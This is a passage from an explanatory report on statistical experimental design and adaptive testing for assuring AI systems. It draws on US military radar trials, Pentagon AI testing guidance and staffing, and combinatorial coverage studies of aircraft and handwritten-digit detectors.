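# Experimental design and adaptive testing in AI assurance

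## What experimental design is and why AI systems strain it

Design of experiments is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which conditions to test. Trials take time and money, so a tester who can run only forty needs the forty that best separate the effects of different conditions. Statisticians developed the core methods in the 1920s for agricultural field trials in England. Chemical manufacturers and weapons testers later adapted them, and testers of AI systems now draw on them too.

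Such testing aims to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will do what its developers claim under stated conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance similarly and calls the structured argument that links the evidence to the claim an assurance case. The stated conditions matter because a system can work well in one place and badly in another. A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions, and combinations of conditions, within which its performance is known and acceptable. Developers of automated cars specify a related "operational design domain" in advance, which describes the conditions in which they intend the car to drive. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests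 that the first claim in the assurance case for a military AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) could require testers to specify a similar bounded envelope. Because a declared domain only states what developers intend, tests have to show how much of it the system can handle.

### One worked example

Suppose a tester varies the lighting and the distance to test a system that detects vehicles in camera images. Lighting and distance are factors, and the settings of a factor, such as day and night, are its levels. The response is the quantity measured, which here is the share of vehicles detected. Over a very large number of trials, the detector would score as follows.

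| | Short range | Long range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 98% | 96% |
| Night | 95% | 60% |

A tester who varies one factor at a time starts with short range by day, where the score is 98%. Moving to long range lowers the score by 2 points. Going back to short range and switching to night lowers it by 3. Adding the two losses predicts a score of 93% for long range at night, but the true figure is 60%. The 33-point gap is an interaction, meaning that the effect of distance depends on the lighting. Moving to long range lowers the score by 2 points by day and by 35 at night. Repeating the first three conditions a thousand times would not reveal this, because the interaction shows up only when long range and night are tested together.

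Multiplying the odds of success (98% is odds of 49 to 1) predicts 90% for the fourth cell, which is hardly better than the prediction from adding percentages. Statisticians often use odds this way, and adding may be the wrong arithmetic here because percentages near 100 have little room to move.

Real tests also contain random error, the variation between trials run under nominally the same conditions. Ten trials at a true rate of 95% may well produce eight hits or ten. In *Science of Test*, Lillard (2014), then technical adviser to the Pentagon's head of operational testing, defined statistical power as the probability that a test will detect a problem if the problem exists. Suppose the tester runs ten trials at night and long range and flags the condition if the detector scores seven hits or fewer. At a true rate of 93%, this rule would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. At the actual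 rate of 60%, it would catch the fault 83% of the time, which is its power. Against a milder fault, with a true rate of 85%, the same ten trials have a power of 18%. The number of trials needed therefore depends on the size of the fault the tester needs to detect. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes power, sample size and method among its criteria for assessing a developer's real-world testing, and counts how people use the system as part of what the test should cover.

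### Full factorials, fractions and space-filling designs

A full factorial design runs every combination of levels. It finds interactions, and it also makes better use of each run, which is less obvious. The National Academies' *A Short History of Experimental Design, with Commentary for Operational Testing* gives an example from the statistician Roger Mead, with three two-level factors and 24 runs. The one-at-a-time plan compares four runs with four for each factor. If a single run has variance σ², the estimated difference has variance σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2. The factorial plan runs each of the eight combinations three times. Half of all 24 runs then have the first factor at its high level and half at its low level, so the comparison is twelve against twelve and the variance falls to σ²/6. The same 24 runs do the same service for the second and third factors. (Pooling the baseline runs would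 bring the one-at-a-time plan down to σ²/3, still twice the factorial figure.)

The number of possible combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Lillard lists twelve factors for a test of an air-dropped weapon, including release altitude, target angle and fuze delay. Twelve factors at two levels each make 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Yet a model with an overall mean, twelve main effects (the effect of each factor averaged over the others) and 66 two-factor interactions has only 79 numbers to estimate. Most of the 4,096 runs would go towards estimating interactions among three or more factors, which are usually small in physical systems.

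A fractional factorial design runs a chosen part of the full set. A half-fraction has half the runs, and a sixteenth-fraction of the twelve-factor design has 256. The price is confounding, in which two effects change together across the runs so that no analysis can pull them apart. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, shows the bluntest case, four runs in which the higher temperature always comes with the weaker catalyst. Subtler cases do more damage because the design looks balanced. Add weather to the detector example, assume that rain has no effect at all, and run this half of the eight combinations:

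| Lighting | Range | Weather | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | Short | Rain | 98% |
| Day | Long | Dry | 96% |
| Night | Short | Dry | 95% |
| Night | Long | Rain | 60% |

Each level of each factor appears twice. The average is 79% in rain and 95.5% in the dry, so rain seems to lower the average by 16.5 points. That whole difference comes from the interaction of lighting and distance, which this design confounds with weather. Running the other four combinations would reveal the mistake, because the dry runs there would average 16.5 points lower than the rain runs, and the two errors would cancel.

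Choosing a fraction therefore requires assuming that some interactions are negligible. Lillard describes a test plan for the F-35 fighter's air-to-ground missions. The test team had 128 possible cases, marked the pairs of factors it expected to interact, and set a minimum of 21 trials. An earlier plan had 16, which Lillard judged insufficient for some conditions. The 21 trials are adequate if the team was right about which factors interact.

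Two-level designs put every run at a corner of the space of conditions, so a test of day and night includes no dusk. Space-filling designs spread runs through the interior. In a Latin hypercube, a common type, a tester with twenty runs divides each factor's range into twenty bands and arranges the runs so that each band contains exactly one. Twenty runs then cover twenty brightness levels and twenty distances. Space-filling designs suit computer simulations, where repeating a run may return the same number, and they suit tests where nobody knows the shape of the response beforehand. But even these designs cannot cover many factors thoroughly, because twelve factors with ten bands each make a trillion combinations, and any practical test leaves nearly all of them untried.

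### Response surfaces

For factors that vary continuously, a tester can fit a function that predicts the response at settings nobody has tried. This is a response surface. The usual choice is a quadratic, which for two factors is

ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + β₁₁x₁² + β₂₂x₂²

Here ŷ is the predicted response, and x₁ and x₂ are the factor settings, usually rescaled so that −1 is the low end of the range and +1 the high end. β₀ is the prediction at the centre, and β₁ and β₂ are the slopes there. β₁₂ is the interaction, the amount by which the slope in one factor changes as the other increases by one unit. β₁₁ and β₂₂ measure curvature, which allows for a response that peaks or bottoms out partway along a range. If day and short range are coded as −1 and night and long range as +1, the detector's four rates give β₀ = 87.25, β₁ = −9.75 for lighting, β₂ = −9.25 for distance and β₁₂ = −8.25.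 These four add up to the 60% rate at night and long range. The curvature terms can't be estimated because each factor was tested at only two settings.

*Response surface designs*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, compares the number of coefficients in a quadratic model, which can represent curvature, with the number of runs in a three-level full factorial design. With four factors, the model has 15 coefficients, but the full factorial takes 81 runs. With six factors, there are 28 coefficients and 729 runs. Adding centre runs to a two-level design can detect curvature but can't show which factor causes it. A central composite design also adds points along each axis, so that each factor's curvature can be estimated. For four factors, it needs 16 corner runs, 8 axial runs and at least one centre run, for a total of at least 25.

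Any such design depends on the assumed shape of the relation being measured. The National Academies describe a tester measuring how hit probability changes as distance varies from 3 to 4 units. The most precise plan for a straight-line relation puts half the runs at each end, but that plan cannot estimate a curve. Straight lines and quadratics can predict success rates above 100%, so when the outcome is a hit or a miss, testers often fit them to the logarithm of the odds instead.

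### From fixed designs to adaptive ones

The designs above are fixed, meaning that the tester draws up the whole list of runs before the first one. That suited agriculture, where results arrive once a season. Ronald Fisher joined the Rothamsted research station in England in 1919 and over the next few years set out principles that testers still use. Replication repeats each treatment so that testers can estimate random error from the experiment itself. Randomization assigns treatments to plots by chance, which protects against hidden differences in the soil. Blocking compares treatments within patches of similar ground. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, brought these principles together and argued for factorial experiments, against the usual advice to ask nature one question at a time. Fisher wrote that "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire" would work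 better. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, remarks that Fisher could not then have named one experiment successfully designed and analysed this way.

Sequential testing was an attractive alternative when munitions were expensive. Abraham Wald developed its theory during the Second World War. The tester follows a rule fixed in advance and decides after each trial whether to accept, reject or continue, so the length of the test depends on the results. In an example from the National Academies, if three failures in ten trials would be grounds for rejecting a weapon, it can make sense to stop and reject it after failures in the first two.

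Industrial experimenters wanted to adjust more than the stopping point as results came in. Box (1999), in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, recalls joining the British chemical company ICI in 1948 and being derided for suggesting designed experiments. The chemists had already tried them, as huge factorials that the statistician had asked them to plan in full at the start, when they knew least. After a few runs they would see that the temperatures were too low or that some factors did not matter, and abandon the plan. Box and Wilson's *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (1951, reprinted 1992) proposed a series of small experiments instead. Experimenters run a small two-level fraction, estimate the slopes, move in the direction of steepest improvement and run another. When the slopes flatten out, they add points and fit a quadratic.

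This is an adaptive design, in which results so far also determine which conditions come next. *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1959, reprinted 1992) gave the idea a mathematical theory. Roughly, after each result the experimenter takes the best-supported hypothesis as provisionally true and picks the experiment that will best separate it from its closest rivals. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) credits Chernoff with a proof that the procedure is asymptotically optimal when the number of possible states of the world is finite, and extends the result to infinitely many. Because the guarantee is asymptotic, it is of limited use to a tester with thirty runs. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973) describes ordinary sequential analysis as the special case in which the experimenter can only repeat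 the same experiment or stop.

In practice, these categories overlap. Lillard reports a trial of submarine sonar software, planned as a fixed design of 110 runs over 16 combinations of software version, sonar array, submarine type and loudness. After a first round, the team used the results to pick the most useful remaining runs. They stopped at 100 runs, with one combination untested, because the new version was already clearly faster (p = 0.002). Lillard mentions no stopping rule set beforehand. Without such a rule, checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of declaring a difference that does not exist, though a result this strong is probably real.

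Box compared exploratory work to a detective's and formal testing to a criminal trial, and complained that statisticians kept giving the detective advice meant for the judge. Assurance needs exploratory work to look for failures, such as the detector's at long range at night, and formal testing to decide by strict rules whether the detector is fit for use.

### Updating a success rate with Bayes' rule

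Many adaptive methods need a running estimate of what the tester knows, which Bayes' rule provides. Under this rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing data is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a tester is 90% sure that the detector scores 93% at night and long range, as the one-at-a-time sum suggests, and gives the remaining 10% to a rate of 60%. In ten trials, the detector gets seven hits and three misses. The probability of that sequence is 0.93⁷ × 0.07³ ≈ 0.00021 under the first hypothesis and 0.6⁷ × 0.4³ ≈ 0.0018 under the second. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.000186 and 0.000179, so the tester's confidence in the 93% figure drops from 90% to about 51%.

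More often the rate could be anything between 0 and 1. A convenient prior is then the beta distribution, which works as if the tester had already seen *a* hits and *b* misses. After *h* hits and *m* misses, the average estimate is (*a* + *h*)/(*a* + *b* + *h* + *m*). Setting *a* = *b* = 1 treats all rates as equally likely. With that prior, seven hits and three misses give an estimate of 8/12, or 67%, and a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 39% and 89%. Seventy hits and thirty misses would narrow that range to roughly 60% to 78%. The National Academies warn that a prior meant to express ignorance can contain more information than its user realises. This matters with only ten trials, because the prior can then noticeably change the estimate.

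### What is different about AI

Most experimental design methods were developed for farm fields, chemical reactors and weapons, whose behaviour engineers could describe with a few measurable factors. A colour image of a million pixels, by contrast, consists of three million numbers. A tester can summarise those numbers as "night" and "long range", but two images with the same summary can differ in many other ways, any of which might cause a detector to miss an object. Random error also has a different meaning here. Many image detectors return the same answer every time they receive the same image, so repeating a run gives no new information. The variation comes from which images the tester happened to pick, so the sampling method becomes part of the experiment.

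Outputs can also change abruptly. DTE&A's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page by the Pentagon office for developmental testing, describes machine-learning systems as often showing "chaotic changes in response to small input variations". A quadratic model assumes a smooth response surface, and a fractional factorial design assumes that high-order interactions are small. Physics often supports these assumptions for a chemical reactor, but it doesn't give the same support for a machine-learning system. Testers therefore have to check both assumptions, and how far results carry over to conditions between test points is an open question.

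Developers of a machine-learning system normally divide their examples into a training set, from which the system learns; a validation set, which they use to compare versions and adjust settings; and a test set, which they hold back to estimate performance on new cases. If they use test results to make choices, the test set becomes a second validation set, and its score tends to overstate the system's performance. Training data also introduces a cause of failure that weapons testers seldom had to consider. The detector may do badly at long range at night because the training set held few such images, and a test set drawn from the same collection will hardly show the problem. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Min, Song and colleagues, 2024) sorts the causes of AI failure into the model, the environment and the data.

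AI systems are also harder to repair. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that developers who find a counterexample cannot adjust the parameters to remove just that fault, because they do not know where in the network it arose. They can retrain, perhaps with more night images, but that may shift all four rates in the detector's table, including the three that were fine. Systems in use also change for other reasons. Kapusta and colleagues list periodic retraining, learning during operation and drift in the incoming data, and call for re-testing after deployment. A sonar upgrade every two years leaves time for a hundred runs on each version, but when versions arrive every few weeks, a tester often has to start from hit and miss counts for a version no longer in service and decide how much weight to give them in the prior for the new one.

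## A radar trial and the US military's rules for testing AI

The US military used designed experiments to test radars, sonars and bombs long before it had to test machine learning, and its advice on AI starts from that practice. In *Radar Detection Performance Using Design of Experiments*, Cortes and Ahner reanalysed data from an old naval radar test to see what a planned design would have gained. They did the study for a Pentagon centre that advises test teams on statistics.

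The original test linked several simulations to reproduce conditions at sea. One objective was to measure how well the radar detected a class of threat-like targets. The team had six factors, which the slides identify only by letter. A, B and F described the target, C and D the environment, and E the radar. With three levels for A and two for each of the others, there were 3 × 2⁵ = 96 combinations. The team wanted 30 runs of each, or 2,880 runs, which would have taken 96 hours, but only 80 hours were available for the whole test, including its other objectives.

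So the team made 670 runs, chosen by informal criteria, and scored each as a pass or a fail. It held F at one setting, which left 48 combinations, or about 14 runs for each if spread evenly. At a true pass rate of 90%, 14 runs give an estimate with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 8 percentage points. The difference between two combinations would have to exceed 20 points to stand out from random error.

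### The redesigned radar test

Cortes and Ahner replaced the pass/fail score with detection range, the distance at which the radar picks up the target. A target detected right at the required range and one detected far beyond it both count as a pass, so detection range gives more information per run. The same runs could also supply other responses, such as the range at which the radar has a firm track. They then fitted three designs to the old data, leaving out F because its data were incomplete.

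| Design | Runs | Power to detect a main effect of one standard deviation | Interactions found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-fraction, high and low settings only | 16 | Not calculable | B with D |
| Full factorial, run twice | 64 | 97% | B with C, B with E |
| Full factorial plus the middle setting of A, run four times | 192 | 99% | B with E |

(One slide lists the 64-run design at 32 runs, but the power table and the analysis both use 64.)

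The power figures follow from the number of runs. In the 64-run design, each main effect compares 32 runs at one setting with 32 at the other. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of that comparison is σ√(1/32 + 1/32) = σ/4. A true effect of σ is then four standard errors, and a test at the usual 5% level needs about two, so it rarely misses such an effect. The 16-run design has to estimate an overall mean, five main effects and ten two-factor interactions. Estimating those 16 numbers uses all 16 runs, so σ can't be estimated. Dropping E, which seemed to have no effect, makes it possible to estimate σ, but the power is then only 37% for an effect of σ, compared with 89% for an effect of 2σ.

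All three designs show that A, B and C strongly affect detection range. They also estimate how the factors interact, which the original pass/fail analysis did not, and the 192-run design can test for curvature. But the 16-run design finds an interaction between B and D (p = 0.04), while the larger designs instead find one between B and E (p = 0.0007 with 64 runs). Cortes and Ahner used a cutoff of p < 0.1. With ten interactions to check, that cutoff produces about one false alarm on average when none of them is real, so the 16-run result for B and D is probably due to chance.

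As a further check, Cortes and Ahner compared predictions with runs at the middle setting of A, which the two smaller designs had not used. Over eight combinations of the other factors, the average error was 7.8 for the 16-run model and 2.0 for the 64-run model. (The slide prints 2.8 for the latter, but the eight errors listed there average 2.0.)

Comparing 64 runs with 2,880 overstates the redesign's advantage, though. The original plan treated each combination separately and assumed nothing about how one related to another. The redesign estimates every effect from all the runs at once, which works if interactions among three or more factors are small and the detection range changes smoothly between settings. Physics makes that smoothness plausible for a radar. The slides compare the fitted model with the radar range equation, in which detection range grows with the fourth root of transmitted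 power, so 10% more power adds about 2.4% to the range.

Old data also have weaknesses. Testers can't randomize the order of runs after the fact, and the estimate of random error depended on which old runs went into the analysis. The run-to-run variance was about three times as large in the 192-run set as in the 64-run set (2.29 against 0.75).

### Running a test in stages

Cortes and Ahner suggest that the team could have started with only 16 runs and added others as needed, the same kind of sequence that Box and Wilson had proposed for chemical plants. The first 16 runs would be the half-fraction, used as a screen to find out which factors matter. With settings coded as −1 and +1, this design sets E equal to the product of the other four factors, E = ABCD. It therefore confounds BD, the interaction of B with D, with the three-factor interaction ACE, and estimates only their sum. If one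 factor turns out to have no effect, the tester can drop it, because the 16 runs form a full factorial in any four of the five factors.

If the BD estimate looks important, the tester runs the other 16 combinations, in which E = −ABCD. The same comparison now estimates BD − ACE. The average of the two estimates gives BD, and half their difference gives ACE. If the weather changes between the two rounds and shifts all the later results by the same amount, the shift biases only the estimate of the five-factor interaction, which hardly anyone expects to matter. The 32 runs together have 76% power to detect an effect of σ.

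In the last stage, the tester adds points in the middle of the ranges and, if necessary, axial points to fit a response surface. Here only A varies continuously, so the surface would be a set of curves along A, one for each combination of the other factors. Curvature in the 192-run data is not significant (p = 0.23), which suggests that straight lines would have been enough.

A test with more factors needs a sparser screen. A 16-run design can estimate the main effects of eight two-level factors separately from two-factor interactions, but it mixes those interactions with one another. The next runs have to separate the interactions that matter. Screening with too few runs is risky, because a factor it misses usually drops out of the later stages. The smallest design that Cortes and Ahner considered for five factors had 12 runs and power under 30%. If testers look at the results after each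 stage, they also need to fix a stopping rule in advance.

Cortes and Ahner also analysed a later test of an improved radar. They dropped E, which cut the number of runs from 64 to 32. This was risky because E had changed the effect of B in the larger designs. D, which had shown no significant effect on the first radar, now had a clear one (p < 0.0001). The run-to-run variance had fallen from 0.75 to 0.14, so random error may have hidden the effect before, or the upgrade may have made the radar more sensitive to D. The effects of B and C also differed between the two radars. When a system changes, testers may need to retest factors that earlier screening ruled out.

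### What the Pentagon asks of AI testers

The US military distinguishes developmental testing, which measures a system's performance while engineers are still building it, from operational testing, which checks whether typical users can carry out missions with it under realistic conditions. The main rules for operational tests of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) issued in December 2024. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers an image detector trained on labelled pictures. Until test procedures mature, it excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its actions, as well as generative AI, including agents built on language models, and other advanced types.

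Under the manual, developers and testers share an ordinary test dataset so that both evaluate the model in the same way. Testers must also have an independent test dataset that developers never see and that shares no items with the training, validation or ordinary test data, so that it doesn't become a second validation set. The independent dataset must represent operational use, allow for erroneous inputs, and contain examples both like and unlike the training data. It may include synthetic data, in which case its value depends partly on how well those data imitate real conditions.

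The manual lists growing the independent dataset as one of the activities for testing an AI model, to cover more of the operating conditions over time. Planners should define that growth in the test documents. A growing dataset can include conditions that nobody thought of at first, but it makes scores harder to compare. A new version that scores 91% on a larger and harder set may be better than an old one that scored 93% on the original. Testers can keep a fixed core of examples for comparison, but if developers see the scores, they learn a little more about that core each time it is reused.

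Test agencies must also define what makes a test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data, and checking whether combinations of features in the operating environment, such as darkness with long range, appear in the dataset. Testers can report the second measure as the share of combinations present. The manual sets no minimum for either measure. A single night image at long range would count as covering that combination, but one image is too few to estimate a detection rate.

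The Pentagon has published two non-binding guidebooks on developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately. Designed experiments may be enough for the average. For the worst case, it recommends search methods that use each test result to help choose the next input, usually in a simulator the military has approved for the purpose. It also warns against test data that are too similar to the training data, because the results will not apply to new conditions, and against data that are too different, because the model may simply fail and testers will learn little.

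The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It lists ten weather factors, from temperature to visibility, as well as terrain, traffic, adversaries and teammates. It estimates that the combinations could number in the billions to trillions. If each factor has only two levels, 30 factors produce over a billion combinations and 40 produce over a trillion.

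The September guidebook recommends breaking the mission and the system into parts, building a test matrix and revising it as results come in. Where testers use a simulation, it suggests fitting a surrogate model, a statistical approximation that takes little computation, to each part, then linking the surrogates and checking their predictions against live tests. Dividing the system can greatly reduce the number of combinations to test. Thirty two-level factors make about 1.07 billion combinations, but two separate parts with 15 factors each have only 65,536 in total. This reduction is valid only if the parts do not affect each other in ways that the division ignores. The guidebook's list of integration risks includes subsystems that perform well separately but fail together.

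### The objection to interpolation

With a designed experiment, testers can study forty two-level factors without running all of the roughly one trillion combinations. A model limited to main effects and two-factor interactions has only 821 coefficients, which a thousand well-chosen runs could estimate. Deciding whether to trust the model's predictions for untested combinations is harder. The Pentagon's developmental test office wrote in the Department of Defense's February guidebook that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible" for many AI components.

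The office reasons that testers can draw conclusions about untested conditions only if they can describe the performance envelope, interpolate between tested points and extrapolate beyond them. For an aircraft, they can define the envelope by altitude, speed and weather. Performance usually changes gradually inside it, and testers know from physics where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. Machine learning has no comparable theory. Bad results may be scattered throughout the envelope, and testers cannot predict where. A designed experiment will then tend to make the system look more predictable than it is. The guidebook cites similar criticism from the Pentagon's chief AI office, which considers current methods insufficient because they predict performance from a small number of test points.

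A simple bound makes the disagreement precise. If the response changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between two sets of conditions, then at a distance *d* from a tested point it can differ from the measured value by at most *L* × *d*. Physics helps engineers find a useful value of *L* for a radar, but for a neural network *L* may be so large that the bound allows almost any result. Testers also cannot reliably infer *L* from the test results, because a narrow failure between two tested points may not affect the result at either.

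The objection is much weaker against claims about averages. A detector's average success rate on a random sample of night images is a sound estimate for the population they came from, even if the detector behaves erratically from one image to the next. Smoothness matters when a tester wants to predict the result in a condition nobody sampled, or to rule out a dangerous failure.

One reply is to spread more points through the interior, as space-filling designs do. The February guidebook also suggests that test points may have to be "denser and wider" than the usual optimal designs provide. This will find large regions of failure but can easily miss small ones. If failures occupy one-thousandth of the envelope, a thousand random points have a 37% chance of missing them all. Increasing the density can also require far more tests. With twelve factors, halving the spacing of a grid takes about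 4,096 times as many points.

Testers can instead concentrate on places where the response changes fast. The guidebook also suggests prioritizing edge cases and conditions with sparse training data. Such a search works well when performance worsens gradually near a failure, such as when a detection rate falls steadily as the light fades. It works badly when good results surround a failure, because nearby results then give no sign of where the failure is. Even if testers find twenty failures, they cannot use that count to estimate how often users will meet one, because they deliberately looked for failures.

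The guidebook's main response is to test throughout development. Testers would examine the data before training, test prototypes, repeat the tests as engineers integrate the model with the rest of the system, and continue after the system enters service. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) made a similar case for the US Air Force, which then had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. Early testing makes faults cheaper to fix, and repeated testing can reveal that retraining has damaged something that used to work. But a new version may behave differently both at the old test points and between them, so ten rounds of tests on ten versions do not give ten times as much evidence about the last version as one round would.

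The February guidebook offers two further tools. Formal methods are mathematical techniques that can sometimes prove a limit on how wrong a trained model's output can be. Runtime assurance pairs the model with a simpler, more dependable controller, and a monitor switches to that controller when the model appears unreliable. The model can then be wrong in places, as long as the monitor detects them in time and the backup can handle them. Testers have to check the monitor, the switching and the backup, because the monitor can miss problems too. Except where a formal proof applies, none of these methods shows that the system will work at every untested point, but they do make the average more reliable and uncover many of the failures.

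### Fewer people to do the testing

DOT&E, the operational test office, has continued to support designed experiments since the arrival of AI. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office says it advocates the method as a way to get the most information from scarce resources, combine data from separate tests and justify a judgement that testing was adequate. It also plans to overhaul test policy and manuals, so the rules for AI may change.

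The office has fewer people to apply those rules. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian positions from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth argued that the office performed redundant functions that the law did not require, and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

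In June 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the effects of the staff cuts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number of positions had partly recovered to 45 by January 2026. Its table of positions by office totals only 89 for May 2025, probably because it omits units that the Pentagon abolished. The number of weapons programmes under the testing office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian position before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop in programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) lists among the reasons completed tests, cancellations, mergers and the office's decisions that some programmes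 no longer needed oversight.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO did not confirm that any faulty system had reached troops because of the cuts. The cuts matter particularly for AI because, as Military Times reported, the Pentagon abolished the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space gained staff.

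In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an invented AI programme through the Pentagon's process for buying software and compared it with an ordinary software project. The core guidance gave weak or no direction on managing training data, deciding when to retrain and dealing with declining performance. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but each programme office had to find and interpret them for itself. Because the programme was invented, the study shows where the guidance is lacking but not how often real programmes go wrong as a result.

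Testing throughout development depends on bringing testers in early and keeping them involved after a system enters service. An earlier audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies, drawing on the iterative testing that leading companies use. Members of Congress wrote in an August 2026 letter that the Pentagon had addressed none of them (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also complained that the operational test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

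## An aircraft detector and the conditions in which it works

An aircraft detector for satellite images can do well on a random test set and still fail over snow or at an unfamiliar airport. Researchers at Virginia Tech have tried to predict such failures from the training data. They list the combinations of conditions that the training images contain and use the list as an estimate of the conditions in which the detector works. The Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI suggests a similar check on test data.

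### Counting combinations

The method comes from software testing, where most faults depend on only two, three or four inputs at once. A tester can therefore find most of them by making sure that every pair or triple of input values appears in some test. Combinatorial coverage applies the same count to a dataset. Suppose each image has a level for every factor, such as season or time of day. Let Uₜ be the set of all valid combinations of *t* factor levels, and Dₜ the set of those that appear at least once in dataset D. The coverage of D is

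CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where the bars mean the number of items in a set. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, give an example with three two-level factors:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

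There are three pairs of factors with four combinations each, so 12 two-way combinations are possible. Ten appear in the table, so two-way coverage is 10/12, or 0.83. The missing two are hair without live birth, and an ocean habitat without live birth. Three-way coverage is only 4/8. Adding a sea turtle, which is hairless, lays eggs and lives in the ocean, would raise two-way coverage to 11/12. Hair without live birth is harder to cover because hardly any animals with hair lay eggs. Someone has to decide whether that combination is valid and belongs in the denominator.

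Lanus and Freeman call each combination an interaction, by which they mean only that two levels occur together, whether or not one factor changes the effect of the other.

To compare two datasets, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced set difference coverage in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*. If S is the source data on which a model trained and T is the target data from the place where it will work, then

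SDCCₜ(T ∖ S) = |Tₜ ∖ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

The numerator counts the combinations that appear in T but not in S. A result of 0 means the training data contain every combination in the target data, and 1 means they contain none of them. Swapping S and T usually changes the result.

Including the correct label as one of the factors helps to reveal shortcuts. A classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow, because its training images included too few huskies in snow. Counting huskies and snow scenes separately would not have revealed this shortage.

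### From Southern to Northern California

The aircraft study used about 22,000 small images from Southern California and 10,000 from Northern California, each labelled as containing a plane or not. A model trained on the southern images lost accuracy on the northern ones, while a model trained on the northern images lost none on the southern ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) explain this difference in terms of coverage.

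The researchers had no records of weather or season, so they computed 12 colour statistics for each image, such as average brightness and the variance of red, and sorted the values of each statistic into three bins. Pairing every bin with each of the two labels gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The southern images contain 60 of these (83%) and the northern images 67 (93%), although the southern set is twice as large. The northern images cover 59 of the 60 southern combinations (98%), while the southern images cover 59 of the 67 northern ones (88%). The eight combinations missing from the south all involve planes in images that are unusually dark or have a high variance in colour or brightness.

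Coverage thus pointed to the direction in which accuracy fell, but with only two directions, an uninformative measure would have had an even chance of doing so. The list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentage, because a developer can use it to decide what to collect. Cody and colleagues also measured a statistical distance between the two sets of images. Misclassified images tended to lie further from the training data, but the distance does not show which conditions are missing.

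The team then used the gaps to choose images for retraining. The southern model scored about 93% on the northern images, against a target of 98%. The team looked at five-way combinations that included the label and found 146 northern images with combinations absent from the southern data. It added these images to the training set and retrained the model. Accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 96%, compared with 95% after adding 146 random northern images. Counting all five-way combinations led the team to select 157 images and raised accuracy to 97%, again compared with 95% for a random choice.

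Part of this advantage may come from how the team ran the test. They removed images from the test set when adding them to the training set, so targeted selection also took unusual and probably difficult images out of the test. If the original model had misclassified all 146, removing them would have raised its score from 93% to about 94.4% without any retraining, enough to account for the one-point advantage and most of the two-point one. A fairer comparison would set aside a common test set before choosing any images. The team did reach 98% by instead adjusting the network's last convolutional layer on 80% of the northern images, but that required about 8,000 labelled examples.

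### Rotated digits

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a neural network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotations. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a map of 25 regions. The map came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. An image counted as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of factor values did not appear in the upright digits.

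| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images | Test combinations missing from training | Training combinations missing from test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
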